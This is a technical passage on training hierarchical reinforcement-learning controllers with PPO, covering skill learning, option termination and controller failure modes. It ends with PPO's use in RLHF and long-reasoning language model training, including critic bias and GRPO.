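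### One clipped objective per level

To get past that limit, the skills can keep learning along with the controller. Li, Florensa and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proposed Hierarchical Proximal Policy Optimization (HiPPO), which has a clipped term for each level:

$$L = \sum_{\text{decisions}} \min\big(\rho^h \hat A^h,\ \text{clip}(\rho^h)\hat A^h\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{steps}} \min\big(\rho^l \hat A^l,\ \text{clip}(\rho^l)\hat A^l\big)$$

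Here $\rho^h$ is the probability ratio for the chosen skill, and $\rho^l$ is the ratio for a single action given that skill. Each level has its own advantage. Separate ratios matter because small changes multiply, as they do for actions with several components. A single ratio for a whole skill could leave the clip range even if the controller had not changed.

Splitting the objective in this way looks like an approximation. The environment receives only actions, and more than one skill could have produced them. The exact probability of a sequence of actions is a sum over all the skills, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. Suppose the controller chose a skill with probability 0.6, and this skill gave each of three actions a probability of 0.5. Another skill, with probability 0.4, would have given each action 0.1. The two contributions are

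$$0.6 \times 0.5^3 = 0.075 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4 \times 0.1^3 = 0.0004$$

The other skill accounts for about half a percent of the total, so ignoring it changes little. Li and colleagues proved that the error shrinks exponentially as the skill gets longer, provided the other skills give the chosen actions low probability, which was about 0.1 in their experiments. The approximate gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the exact one, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical directions.

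The approximation matters even less than this suggests, because the program can record its choice of skill as another action. The two-part gradient is then correct on average, however similar the skills are, although it can be noisier than the version that sums over skills. Rho and colleagues justify their separate objectives this way.

HiPPO also varies how long skills last. Each time the controller chooses, the program draws a length between 5 and 15 steps at random, and both levels receive the remaining time as an input. Li and colleagues compared this with fixed ten-step skills and with flat PPO on a task where a simulated robot collects apples for a reward of 1 each and avoids bombs. All the hierarchical agents had six skills, which they learned from scratch. The returns were:

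| Robot | Flat PPO | HiPPO, fixed length | HiPPO, random length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 2.72 | 4.38 | 5.11 |
| Ant | 2.25 | 3.84 | 3.22 |

Both versions clearly beat flat PPO, but which length worked better depended on the robot. Flat PPO that repeated each action for several steps also did worse than HiPPO, so more persistent exploration does not fully explain the gain. Without clipping, the hierarchical policy gradient was unstable.

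The size of the gain may not be reliable, because each average covers only five seeds and both methods used the same learning rate. The paper lists that rate as 0.003, ten times OpenAI's value for robots. If that figure is right, it may have worked poorly for flat PPO.

Random lengths were meant to make the skills more robust. When the robots' mass, friction or other physical properties changed after training, HiPPO with random lengths lost a smaller share of its return than HiPPO with fixed lengths in six of eight tests. Flat PPO usually lost an even smaller share, but its return was still the lowest of the three in every test.

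HiPPO can also start from pretrained skills. In one test, the robot had learned skills that moved it as fast as possible, but the new task penalised speed. A controller over frozen skills learned as quickly as HiPPO at first but levelled off at a lower return. This suggests training the controller over frozen skills first and letting the skills change only if performance stops improving.

### Skills for a family of tasks

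Skills are more valuable if the robot can use them again on a new task. Frans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies*, trained one set of skills across many related tasks, with a separate controller for each task. The method repeats the following cycle:

1. Pick a task and start a new, untrained controller.
2. Train only the controller for a while, with the skills frozen.
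3. Train the controller and the skills together.
4. Discard the controller, keep the skills and pick another task.

The warm-up in step 2 keeps an untrained controller's bad choices from damaging the skills. Discarding the controller each time favours skills that a new controller can quickly learn to use over skills that suit one particular controller. The example command in the released *Meta-Learning Shared Hierarchies* code uses two skills, 20 rounds of warm-up and 30 rounds of joint training.

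*Learning a hierarchy*, by Frans, Ho and colleagues, describes a simulated ant that trained on nine mazes and learned skills it could combine to solve them. A controller could then use the same skills on a larger task. The skills moved the ant in different directions, although nobody had set this as a goal. Frans and colleagues also report that the skills helped on obstacle courses with rare rewards, and that in another experiment a humanoid learned to walk and crawl with the same policy.

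The extra training schedule is worth using only if there really is a family of tasks. Li and colleagues tried it on their own tasks, using the published settings for an ant experiment, and found no benefit over training both levels together throughout. Their random variations of walls, apples and bombs may have been too similar to one another to need a new controller each time.

### A decision at every step

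The designs so far need a special discount because the controller chooses only when a skill ends. In *DAC*, Zhang and Whiteson (2019) avoid this by having the controller choose at every environment step. Their Double Actor-Critic describes the hierarchy as two ordinary Markov decision processes. In the controller's process, the state includes the skill that was running at the previous step, and the action is the skill to run now. In the skills' process, the state includes the skill running now, and the action is a single move. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, standard policy gradient methods, including PPO, therefore work on both levels without change.

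Suppose the robot is delivering a parcel and the skill has a 10% chance of ending at this step. If it ends, the controller would choose deliver, fetch or recharge with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probabilities for the skill to run now are then:

- deliver: $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$
- fetch: $0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.03$
- recharge: $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$

PPO can learn both when to end a skill and what to do next from these probabilities. Each decision takes one step, so the ordinary discount is correct. The two levels can share a critic, because the controller's value for a state is the average of the three skills' values there, weighted by the probabilities above.

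This approach lengthens the chain of decisions again, from 15 high-level decisions in 600 steps to 600. Most of them only continue the current skill, but credit for a distant reward has to pass back through every step. Clipping also restricts rare choices more than common ones. With a clip range of 0.2, the probability of switching to fetch can rise only from 0.03 to 0.036 before its gradient stops, while the probability of continuing can rise from 0.95 to 1 without reaching the limit. The same limit on rare actions can trap a flat policy on the second-best choice.

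Double Actor-Critic with PPO beat flat PPO and earlier methods for learning options when the agent moved from one task to another. Reusable skills should help most in this setting, so the result does not show that the method is better on a single task.

*SOAP-RL* (2024) also computes advantages at every environment step. Its critic takes the state and the active skill as input, and its advantage estimate averages over the possible next skills instead of using only the sampled one.

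*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017), an earlier combination of PPO and options, only partly applies PPO. It clips the updates to the skills, but the controller takes repeated plain policy gradient steps on the same data, which is the kind of reuse PPO's clipping is meant to restrain. If code is described as "hierarchical PPO", it is therefore worth checking that the controller's objective also has a clipped term.

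### Thirty billion steps of NetHack

Most of these experiments used millions of steps, whereas flat PPO agents often train on billions. Hierarchies are hard to run in parallel because different copies of the environment are running different skills, with different rewards, at the same time. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using a single network for the controller and all the skills. An extra input indicates which of them is active, and the program computes the advantages for all of them in one backward pass over the rollout.

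Scalable Option Learning (SOL) processed 43,000 steps per second on a single graphics processor in NetHack, a dungeon game whose successful episodes last tens of thousands of steps. A flat agent processed 50,000, and four earlier hierarchical programs processed between 55 and 1,200. SOL's run of 30 billion steps took about two weeks. At 1,200 steps per second, the fastest earlier program would have needed more than nine months.

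In SOL, unlike in HiPPO, each skill has its own reward, while the controller receives the task reward. In NetHack, one skill is rewarded for raising the game score and the other for regaining health. When the controller switches skills, the program uses the old skill's critic to estimate what that skill would have earned if it had continued. The controller's next choice therefore does not change the old skill's goal.

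Henaff and colleagues compared SOL with flat PPO, with flat PPO that also received the skills' rewards, and with a version of HiPPO built on the same fast code:

| Task | Other methods | SOL |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting zombies, with retreats to heal | levelled off at about 5 kills | much higher, still improving |
| Collecting gold before leaving by the stairs | 20 to 23 points | close to the maximum of 28 |
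| Maze where the agent must first move away from the goal | 0% success | about 70% success |
| NetHack, 30 billion steps | all similar | higher, still improving |

The gold task shows why the flat agents got stuck. An agent has 40 steps and can earn 20 points either by collecting gold the whole time or by going straight to the stairs. The best plan is to collect gold for 16 steps, worth 8 points, and then walk 24 steps to the stairs for another 20. A flat agent that already follows one of the 20-point strategies gains little from small changes towards the other. SOL's controller only had to learn when to make a single switch from collecting gold to walking to the stairs.

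HiPPO did no better than flat PPO on NetHack, so hierarchy alone was not enough. Adding the skills' rewards to a flat agent did not help either. Combining the two produced the gain, but this requires someone to know which skills would be useful. In the two smaller games, SOL could learn some of its skill rewards by itself. It trained more slowly this way but reached similar final scores. Flat PPO solved the easier mazes with enough training, so hierarchy was unnecessary there.

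SOL's controller also chooses how long to run each skill, in powers of two from 1 to 128 steps. In the gold task, it learned to collect gold for exactly 16 steps. On the two smaller games, a good fixed length worked about as well as learned lengths but, unlike them, had to be tuned to the task. On NetHack, a fixed length of 16 did worse.

When skill lengths differ this much, the discount correction should matter. The paper's formulas discount every environment step, but its printed code adds up the rewards within each decision without discounting, then applies the discount of 0.99 once per decision. One 128-step decision therefore multiplies later value by 0.99, while 128 one-step decisions multiply it by 0.28. This gives the controller an incentive to choose long skills, which it did choose more often than short ones. Henaff and colleagues attribute the absence of very short skills to the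 entropy bonus, but the discounting may have contributed.

### Masks for skills that cannot start

The definition of an option includes the states where it may start, but most of the systems above let every skill start anywhere. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) learned these starting conditions and used them as action masks. The method divides recordings of successful play into skills, finds sequences of skills that recur, and trains a policy to imitate each skill. Classifiers learn where each skill can start and when it should end. A PPO controller then chooses among the skills that can start in the current state, including longer skills made of several shorter ones in sequence.

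In Craftax, the controller had to make a wooden pickaxe for a single reward of 1. It came close to the best possible return after about 30,000 environment steps, over ten seeds. PPO with single moves never solved the task. In Minecraft, the task was to collect a log. The controller succeeded half the time, and PPO with single moves failed again.

The flat agent had a harder problem because it had no recordings of successful play, which the skills were learned from. But imitation alone also scored zero in Craftax, so PPO's choices among the skills contributed to the result. The controller with longer skills did better than one with only the basic skills, which suggests that shortening the chain of decisions helped.

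Unlike a hand-written rule, a learned mask can block a skill because a classifier wrongly predicts that the skill cannot start. The controller then never tries the skill in that situation, so no reward can correct the mistake. Better skills or classifiers might have reduced the controller's failures in Minecraft, since a version that used the game's true skill labels succeeded every time.

### Learning both levels through self-play

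Rho and colleagues trained both levels from scratch by having simulated robots compete against earlier versions of themselves. The games included sumo wrestling between four-legged robots, air hockey between robot arms and boxing between humanoids. Every ten steps, the high-level controller picks one of five or six low-level skills. The controller receives information about the whole game, while the skills receive information only about the robot's own body. Each level has its own critic and PPO objective. The controller's reward comes from the game, and the skills get an additional reward when a classifier can identify which one is running.

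The entropy coefficient was 40 times larger for the controller than for the skills in sumo (0.02 versus 0.0005), and 100 times larger in boxing. The larger entropy bonus keeps the controller from relying on only a few skills. Each rollout covered only 32 steps per copy of the game, enough for about three controller decisions, but running 4,096 copies made up for this by providing about 13,000 decisions in total.

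Training did not break down, and the controller kept using several skills in every game. The final agents won or drew more than half their games against every earlier version, and four people won only 2 of 20 sumo games against the trained robot. People could also replace the controller, choosing skills with a keyboard to steer the robots through mazes the robots had not trained on. Rho and colleagues compared the learned skills with those from other discovery methods, but did not compare how well the agents and a flat PPO policy played. The experiment is therefore good evidence that PPO can train both levels together, but not that the hierarchy made the robots better at the games.

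## Why high-level controllers fail to learn

Rho and colleagues' simulated robots learned at both levels, but many hierarchies fail because the skills change while the controller is learning to use them, one skill dominates, skills end too early or too late, or the controller makes too few decisions to learn from. These problems affect most hierarchical methods. PPO adds to them, mainly because its clipping doesn't account for what a skill does after the controller chooses it.

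Much of the evidence comes from *option-critic*, a 2017 algorithm that uses the task reward to learn a set of skills, when to end each one, and which to choose. Its results apply to PPO only where the two algorithms share a mechanism.

### Skills that change after the choice

The high-level probability ratio depends only on the choice of skill. If training changes the "fetch" skill but not how often the controller chooses it, the ratio stays at 1.

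Suppose the delivery robot has little charge left and chooses between fetching a parcel and recharging, with a probability of 0.5 each. Fetching takes ten correct moves in a row, and at this charge level one mistake ruins the attempt. The skill makes each correct move with probability 0.8, so it succeeds $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, of the time. One round of training raises that probability to 0.96. Each low-level ratio is then 1.2, which is still within the usual clip range, but the skill now succeeds 66% of the time. If a success is worth 0.9 and recharging is worth 0.4:

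| | When the rollout was collected | After the skill's update |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing fetch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected return from fetch | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Expected return from recharge | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Advantage of fetch | −0.15 | +0.10 |

PPO still trains the controller with the old advantage of −0.15, so it makes fetching less likely just as fetching becomes the better choice. The next rollout will contain the new outcomes, but the critic may take longer to adjust. If the critic still predicts 0.25 for this state, recharging will seem better than average too, although its true advantage is now −0.10.

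Clipping at the low level does not prevent this, because small changes in the probability of each move compound over ten moves. A KL limit on the skills works better. Raising the probability of a correct move from 0.8 to 0.96 produces a KL divergence of about 0.18 per move. Stopping the update at 0.015 would hold that probability to about 0.86 and the success rate to about 23%.

In any method that trains both levels together, each level's learning target changes as the other level learns. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the equation defining the best values at one level contains the policy of the other. The low level is also affected because the controller keeps changing when and where it calls each skill.

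Changes in low-level skills harm PPO less than methods that store old experience, because PPO discards each rollout after one round of updates. A replay buffer can hold decisions carried out by skills that changed long ago. To correct for this, HIRO (2018), whose controller sets target states for the low level, replaces the target in each stored decision with one that would explain the recorded actions under the current low-level policy. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) objects that the controller then learns nothing directly about the target it actually chose.

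Freezing the skills is the surest remedy. *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025) does this for a PPO controller that coordinates traffic signals along a corridor. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses a low level with no learnable parameters, so low-level learning cannot change the problem the controller has to solve.

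Training in phases is a compromise, since frozen skills limit the controller. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical methods, describes a common version in which the agent first learns the skills while choosing among them at random. Zhang and Whiteson note that, in theory, the two levels should take turns, each learning from fresh data while the other stays fixed, but they train both levels on the same data because it uses less experience.

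Another approach is to steer the controller towards what the low level can already do. *S3* (2026) trains a model to predict where the low level will end up when given a target, and rewards the controller for choosing targets with predictable outcomes. This should make the controller's data more reliable, but it could favour easy targets over useful ones.

### One skill gets all the practice

Suppose the robot starts with two untrained skills, A and B. By luck, A delivers a parcel in 30% of its first runs and B in 20%. PPO makes the controller more likely to pick A, and A's early lead grows, just as it does with single actions. Once the controller picks A 95% of the time, A gets about 190 practice runs in 200 decisions and B gets about 10. A improves and B hardly changes, even if B could have become the better skill.

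This is harder to escape than getting stuck on a single move. Going left works just as well however rarely the robot tries it, but a neglected skill stays bad at its task, so its advantage really is negative. Brief exploration by the controller will only confirm that. B needs enough runs to improve before the controller evaluates it.

Option-critic and Double Actor-Critic share this problem with PPO, since they also update only the skill that is running. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* gives an example with PPO-trained skills. In standard locomotion tasks, the agent used one of its two skills only at the start of the episode, to gain speed. When a one-legged robot had to get past slippery blocks of ice, it used one skill for open ground and both to cross a block. The agent with two skills was also the only one to solve that task. Using a single skill may therefore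 be reasonable when a task has no natural parts.

When the task does have parts, a larger entropy bonus for the controller helps, as in Rho and colleagues' self-play games. Having the controller choose skills at random at first also gives each skill some practice. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a third remedy, the Interest Option-Critic, which learns the states where each skill should be available, so that no single skill can cover the whole task.

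### Skills that become copies of one another

The controller can also keep using all its skills while they converge on the same behaviour. If every skill earns only the task reward, nothing pushes them apart. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, add a reward for being different. In each state, the active skill $z$ earns

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, z) \,\Big\|\, \sum_{z'} \pi_{\text{high}}(z' \mid s)\, \pi(\cdot \mid s, z')\Big)$$

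which measures how far its action probabilities are from the average over all skills, weighted by how often the controller would choose them. Suppose one skill goes right with probability 0.9 and left with 0.1, a second does the opposite, and the controller chooses them equally often. The average is 0.5 for each direction and both skills earn 0.37. If the two skills were identical, they would earn nothing.

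The diversity reward does little once the controller has settled on one skill. If the controller chooses the first skill 99% of the time, the average is almost the same as that skill's own probabilities, so the skill earns less than 0.001. The second skill would earn about 1.7 per step but almost never runs. The controller receives only the task reward, so the diversity reward does not train it to choose the second skill more often. A diversity reward can discourage skills from copying each other, but it needs an entropy bonus alongside it to keep the controller from settling on one.

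Ahmad and colleagues tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The weight of the diversity reward fell from 1 to 0.05 during training. DIAYN first learns skills from a diversity reward alone, while HiPT trains its skills on the task reward alone. All methods trained for ten million steps with the same set of partners. The table gives their average scores with unfamiliar computer partners.

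| Kitchen | Flat PPO | DIAYN | HiPT | Ahmad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 137.7 | 33.8 | 117.9 | 173.0 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 90.6 | 1.5 | 86.2 | 140.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 83.9 | 22.5 | 96.0 | 115.4 |
| Counter Circuit | 51.3 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 60.4 |
| Forced Coordination | 36.7 | 1.3 | 35.6 | 44.3 |

Agents trained with both rewards scored 18% to 55% higher than flat PPO. The diversity reward alone was nearly useless, presumably because skills can differ in ways unrelated to cooking. HiPT did no better than flat PPO in four of the five kitchens, so a hierarchy does not necessarily improve performance. However, the comparison with HiPT does not isolate the effect of the diversity reward, because HiPT also ends its skills at random, whereas Ahmad and colleagues' agent learns when to end them. They also did not test their method without the diversity reward.

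### Extra skills can hide broken ones

Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, found that performance can rise as the programmer adds skills for reasons other than the hierarchy working. They ran option-critic with 350 random seeds in a grid of four connected rooms, which is small enough to work out the best moves in every state. They could therefore check whether each skill favoured one of those moves.

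A typical skill favoured a wrong move in about 59% of states, whether the agent had one skill or eight. But the eight skills were wrong in different states, so the share of states where every skill was wrong fell from 59% with one skill to 4% with eight. In the same test, the average journey fell from about 960 steps to 220. In 43% of states, the controller chose a wrong skill although a right one was available.

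Learning failed because the softmax saturated. Option-critic's original settings multiply each advantage by 250 before it reaches the softmax, so the policy in a given state can become nearly fixed on the first move that happens to look good. PPO's usual settings scale advantages far less, but a neural version of option-critic with much milder settings than the original also failed with one skill.

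In a second test, Liu and Jing mixed 10% random moves into the latter half of training. With one skill, the final journey shortened from 307 steps to 55, measured without the random moves, and every seed improved. With eight skills, it lengthened slightly, from 56 steps to 60. A PPO user can run a similar check by training a single skill with a larger entropy bonus before adding more skills.

### Skills that end too soon or never

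A policy can be optimal even if it chooses a skill again at every step, so the task reward does not favour skills that last. Option-critic raises the probability of ending a skill wherever another skill has a higher estimated value. In the version that Liu and Jing analysed, the update uses the current skill's estimated value minus that of the best skill. This difference is never positive, so the update can raise the probability of ending but never lower it. Each time noise makes another skill look better, the current one becomes more likely to end in that state, and over time the agent switches at almost every step. *Reinforcement Learning* reports the same behaviour in Double Actor-Critic.

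Liu and Jing proved that learned endings of this kind cannot reliably help. If the controller and the ending rule use the same value estimates, the rule makes the agent choose again at every step. If the controller is also exploring, the rule can block it from trying other skills. Their experiments with rare rewards fit this result. Compared with forced switching at every step, learned endings shortened journeys by 12% to 24% with two skills but lengthened them by 11% to 37% with eight. Their tests with neural networks showed no consistent pattern.

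The usual remedy is a *deliberation cost*, a penalty $\eta$ for ending a skill. The probability of ending then rises only if

$$Q(s, \omega) + \eta < V(s)$$

where $Q(s,\omega)$ is the value of continuing skill $\omega$ and $V(s)$ is the value of choosing again. Suppose continuing to fetch is worth 0.60 and choosing again is worth 0.61. With $\eta = 0.02$, the robot becomes more likely to continue. If the route is blocked and fetching falls to 0.50, it becomes more likely to stop. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), which introduced the cost, reports skills that last and end mainly at junctions.

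The right cost depends on the size of the rewards. If a delivery earned 100 instead of 1, a cost of 0.02 would have almost no effect. In the experiments with PPO-trained skills, a higher cost did not consistently improve results, partly because returns differed in scale between tasks and grew during training.

A cost based on how long a skill has lasted avoids one fixed penalty but can cause the opposite failure. Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, compared several costs in the four-room grid, using four skills and ten seeds:

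| Cost of ending a skill | Steps to the goal | Average skill length | Switches per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Fixed, 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 | 10.3 |
| Fixed, 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Lower for longer-lasting skills | 68.7 | 27.3 | 1.0 |
| Opportunity cost | 19.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The longest skills went with by far the longest journeys, so skill length is a poor measure of success. The last row uses Ammoura and colleagues' own method, in which the cost of ending a skill is its value minus the value of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is better. If fetching is worth 0.60 and recharging 0.40, the cost of ending the fetch is 0.20. If the value of fetching falls to 0.30, the cost is zero. A network learns to predict this gap. It cannot learn the cost by maximising return, because the cost only reduces the return and training would drive it to zero.

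They also moved the goal partway through training in Pinball, a task in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. The new method succeeded in 52% of the next ten episodes, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for a duration-based cost. Results varied widely between seeds, and all three methods eventually recovered in every seed. The idea is promising, but it relies on accurate values for every skill, and these tests did not use PPO.

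PPO can treat ending a skill as one more action. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the choice of skill, the move and the decision to stop each their own clipped ratio. The stopping decision also needs a suitable advantage, which is the value of choosing again minus the value of continuing. The advantage of having chosen the skill is a different quantity. Ahmad and colleagues train stopping with that second kind, and in their printed loss,

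$$-\big[\hat A \log \beta + (1 - \hat A)\log(1-\beta)\big]$$

the best stopping probability $\beta$ equals the average advantage whenever that lies between 0 and 1. A skill that did better than expected would then be more likely to end, the reverse of option-critic's rule. Their agent scored well, so its code may differ from the formula, but anyone copying the loss should check the sign.

A fixed skill length avoids these problems and is the sensible starting point. If the controller chooses the length, as in Scalable Option Learning, an entropy bonus may prevent one-step skills. Henaff and colleagues reason that running a skill once for 16 steps earns about the same reward as running it twice for eight steps each, so the bonus favours a mixture of lengths.

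### Few decisions and unclear blame

Suppose a controller with ten-step skills makes 205 decisions in a rollout, all in the same state, and tries each of three skills equally often. Suppose also that two of the skills succeed 60% and 50% of the time. The estimated difference between those two has a standard error of about 8.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the true difference of 10, so the worse skill will often look better. With 2,048 decisions, the standard error falls to 2.7 points. Real rollouts are spread over many states, which makes the estimates noisier. Clipping limits how far one misleading rollout can move the controller, but it does not make the estimates more accurate.

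Even when the outcome is clear, PPO can penalise the wrong level of the controller. If the robot chooses to fetch and returns without a parcel, the choice may have been wrong or the skill may have failed. The high-level advantage is negative in both cases, so PPO can make the controller avoid a choice that would be right with a better skill. The opposite error occurs at the low level when the skill earns only the task reward. If the robot fetches perfectly when it should have recharged, PPO makes all the skill's good moves less likely.

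Giving each skill its own reward, such as 1 for picking up a parcel, lets the skill learn from a good fetch even when fetching was the wrong choice. The controller can still get a poor return for a good choice when the skill fails, so it helps to log each skill's success rate separately from the return that follows. If fetching succeeds 20% of the time, the skill needs more training. If it succeeds 95% of the time and returns are still poor, the problem is the controller's choice or the state in which the skill leaves the robot, which may not have come up in the next skill's training.

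These problems also make results vary between seeds. In the Pinball experiments, the fixed-cost method with a discount factor of 0.99 succeeded in 82.6% of its first 250 episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points across ten seeds. Since no seed can exceed 100%, a spread that wide means at least one did very badly. After the goal moved, two seeds never recovered, whereas all ten recovered with a discount factor of 0.999. Papers should report how many seeds failed as well as the average, because the average alone doesn't show this.

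*Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026) compared rewards on longer tasks, keeping PPO as the learner and changing only the reward. Its method used a vision-language model to identify the current subgoal, such as picking up a key, and a reward function written by a language model to give credit for progress. In MiniGrid's DoorKey task, PPO with only the final reward learned slowest and varied most across four seeds, though it eventually reached the maximum return and sometimes finished about 5% higher than the subgoal method.

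In BabyAI's Unlock-to-Unlock task, which has two locked doors, only PPO and the subgoal method trained in all three seeds. Two other reward methods worked in one seed each and a third worked in none, because their reward predictors became numerically unstable. PPO was slow on this task but did not cause these failures.

The policy in these experiments chose single moves, so the results show how PPO handles long tasks with rare rewards, not how it handles choosing among skills. Three or four seeds are also too few to establish reliability. A method that fails on 20% of seeds has a 51% chance of succeeding on all three seeds if three are run, and an 11% chance of succeeding on all ten if ten are run.

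### Training the skills that were not chosen

Off-policy learning could ease the shortage of practice by letting one skill learn from another's moves. For example, the fetch skill could learn from the moves the robot makes when it passes the parcel shelf during a delivery. PPO can't easily use those moves because the two skills choose actions with different probabilities. If fetch would go left with probability 0.9 and the delivery skill went left with probability 0.05, PPO's probability ratio is 18 before any training. Clipping then removes the gradient for moves that turned out better than expected, while moves that turned out worse keep a gradient 18 times the normal size.

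Q-learning has no such ratio. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) gives every skill its own reward and Q-network, and trains all the skills on every step, whichever one is acting. The method extends *parallelised Q-networks* (PQN), which avoid very old data by replacing the replay buffer with many copies of the environment. Another Q-network chooses a skill at every step. In two other versions, rules written by a language model and checked by hand either choose the skill or narrow the options.

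The experiments used six seeds per game. In the submarine game Seaquest, the skills learned to rescue divers as well as shoot, while the baselines mostly learned to shoot. One baseline was a hierarchy without separate skill rewards, so those rewards probably mattered as much as the extra training data.

Emunds and colleagues compared their hierarchical agents with flat PPO on Seaquest and Kangaroo. Their agents usually matched or beat PPO's game score and made more progress towards the goals in the games' manuals. But PPO received only the game score as its reward, while the hierarchical agents had rewards based on the manuals. They did not test PPO as the controller over the same skills, so the experiment does not show that Q-learning chooses skills better than PPO does.

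### Soft actor-critic and language models as controllers

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy method that rewards entropy at every step. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Elashaal, Hfaiedh and colleagues, 2026) uses SAC at both levels for simulated search and rescue and reports better results than flat SAC, but does not compare its method with PPO. Its controller outputs a continuous target instead of choosing from a list, and its replay buffer brings back the problem of decisions made with outdated skills. The paper therefore gives no reason to replace PPO for choosing among a few discrete skills.

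A language model needs no training to choose among skills, so it avoids the shortage of decisions to learn from. Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, used Gemma 3 27B to direct two players in a team game about holding a zone. Every half second, the model assigned each player one of four skills: navigate, fight, secure the zone or retreat. Each skill had been trained separately with PPO and then kept fixed.

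The language model's team won 67.0% of 1,000 games against flat PPO and lost 19.2%. The flat agents killed about two opponents for every death but often lost anyway, because they had become better at fighting than at holding the zone. The comparison is uneven, since the language model received information about the whole game and each flat agent had only its own view.

A hand-written set of rules did about as well as the language model with the same four skills. The rules beat flat PPO in 72.2% of games. Against the language model, they won 51.5% of games and lost 46.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Hösch and colleagues suspect that the language model sometimes switched skills too early and could not tell how well a skill was going. They did not train a PPO controller over the four skills, so we don't know how one would have ranked. When skills have purposes this clear,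 a learned controller should first be compared with a few hand-written rules and be expected to beat them.

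## PPO when each action is a token of text

A language model writes through a series of discrete choices, each time using a softmax policy to draw one *token*, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. The delivery robot chooses between left, right and wait in the same way, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries or more, and a long answer takes thousands of choices.

In the usual formulation, set out in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025), the state is the prompt plus every token so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added, so transitions are deterministic. The episode ends when the model samples an end token. Usually only that last step earns a reward, and the discount factor is 1.

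### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. Early systems relied mainly on PPO for this step, according to Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. The objective is

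$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R - \beta \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. This KL penalty does a different job from clipping. Clipping discourages large changes within one round, but many small rounds can still take the policy a long way. The penalty discourages distance from the starting model over the whole run. It matters because a reward model is only reliable on text like its training data, and a policy that moves far enough away can find text that scores well and reads badly.

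When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the case for the penalty is weaker. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero because a rule-based check is harder to exploit. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) kept a small penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.0001, arguing that it steadies training when the starting model already reasons well.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

PPO's critic has to predict the final reward from every unfinished answer. Yuan and colleagues traced PPO's failure on long reasoning to the critic. They trained a model with 32 billion weights on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With the usual RLHF settings, answers soon became much shorter and accuracy fell.

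The first fault was in the critic's starting weights, which RLHF programs often copy from the reward model. That model has only learned to score complete answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. Suppose an answer has an expected reward of 0.5 throughout, but the copied critic predicts 0.1 near the start and 0.5 near the end. The predicted value rises with almost every token, so the one-step errors are positive, and early tokens accumulate more of them than late ones. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias drives the model towards short answers. To correct it, they freeze the policy and train the critic on observed rewards before PPO starts.

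The second fault was the setting of $\lambda$, which controls how much weight generalised advantage estimation gives to later errors. At the usual value of 0.95, almost none of the final reward's direct signal reaches a token 1,000 places earlier. The fix was to set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets, so that the critic learns from the actual final reward, and to keep $\lambda$ below 1 for the policy's advantages.

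With both changes, a method called VC-PPO, the AIME score rose from 5.6 to 41.9. (The paper's headline figure of 49.0 comes from runs that allowed longer answers.) Setting the policy's $\lambda$ to 0.95 or 0.99 gave scores of 41.3 and 41.9, while 1.0 gave 29.4, so a well-trained critic was still worth using. How much each change contributed is less clear. The version without separate values of $\lambda$ has the same scores as the run with $\lambda = 1$ on AIME and two other measures, so it probably used 1 for both networks. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the critic's targets.

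### Comparing answers instead of training a critic

Many groups took the simpler course of removing the critic. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) draws several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

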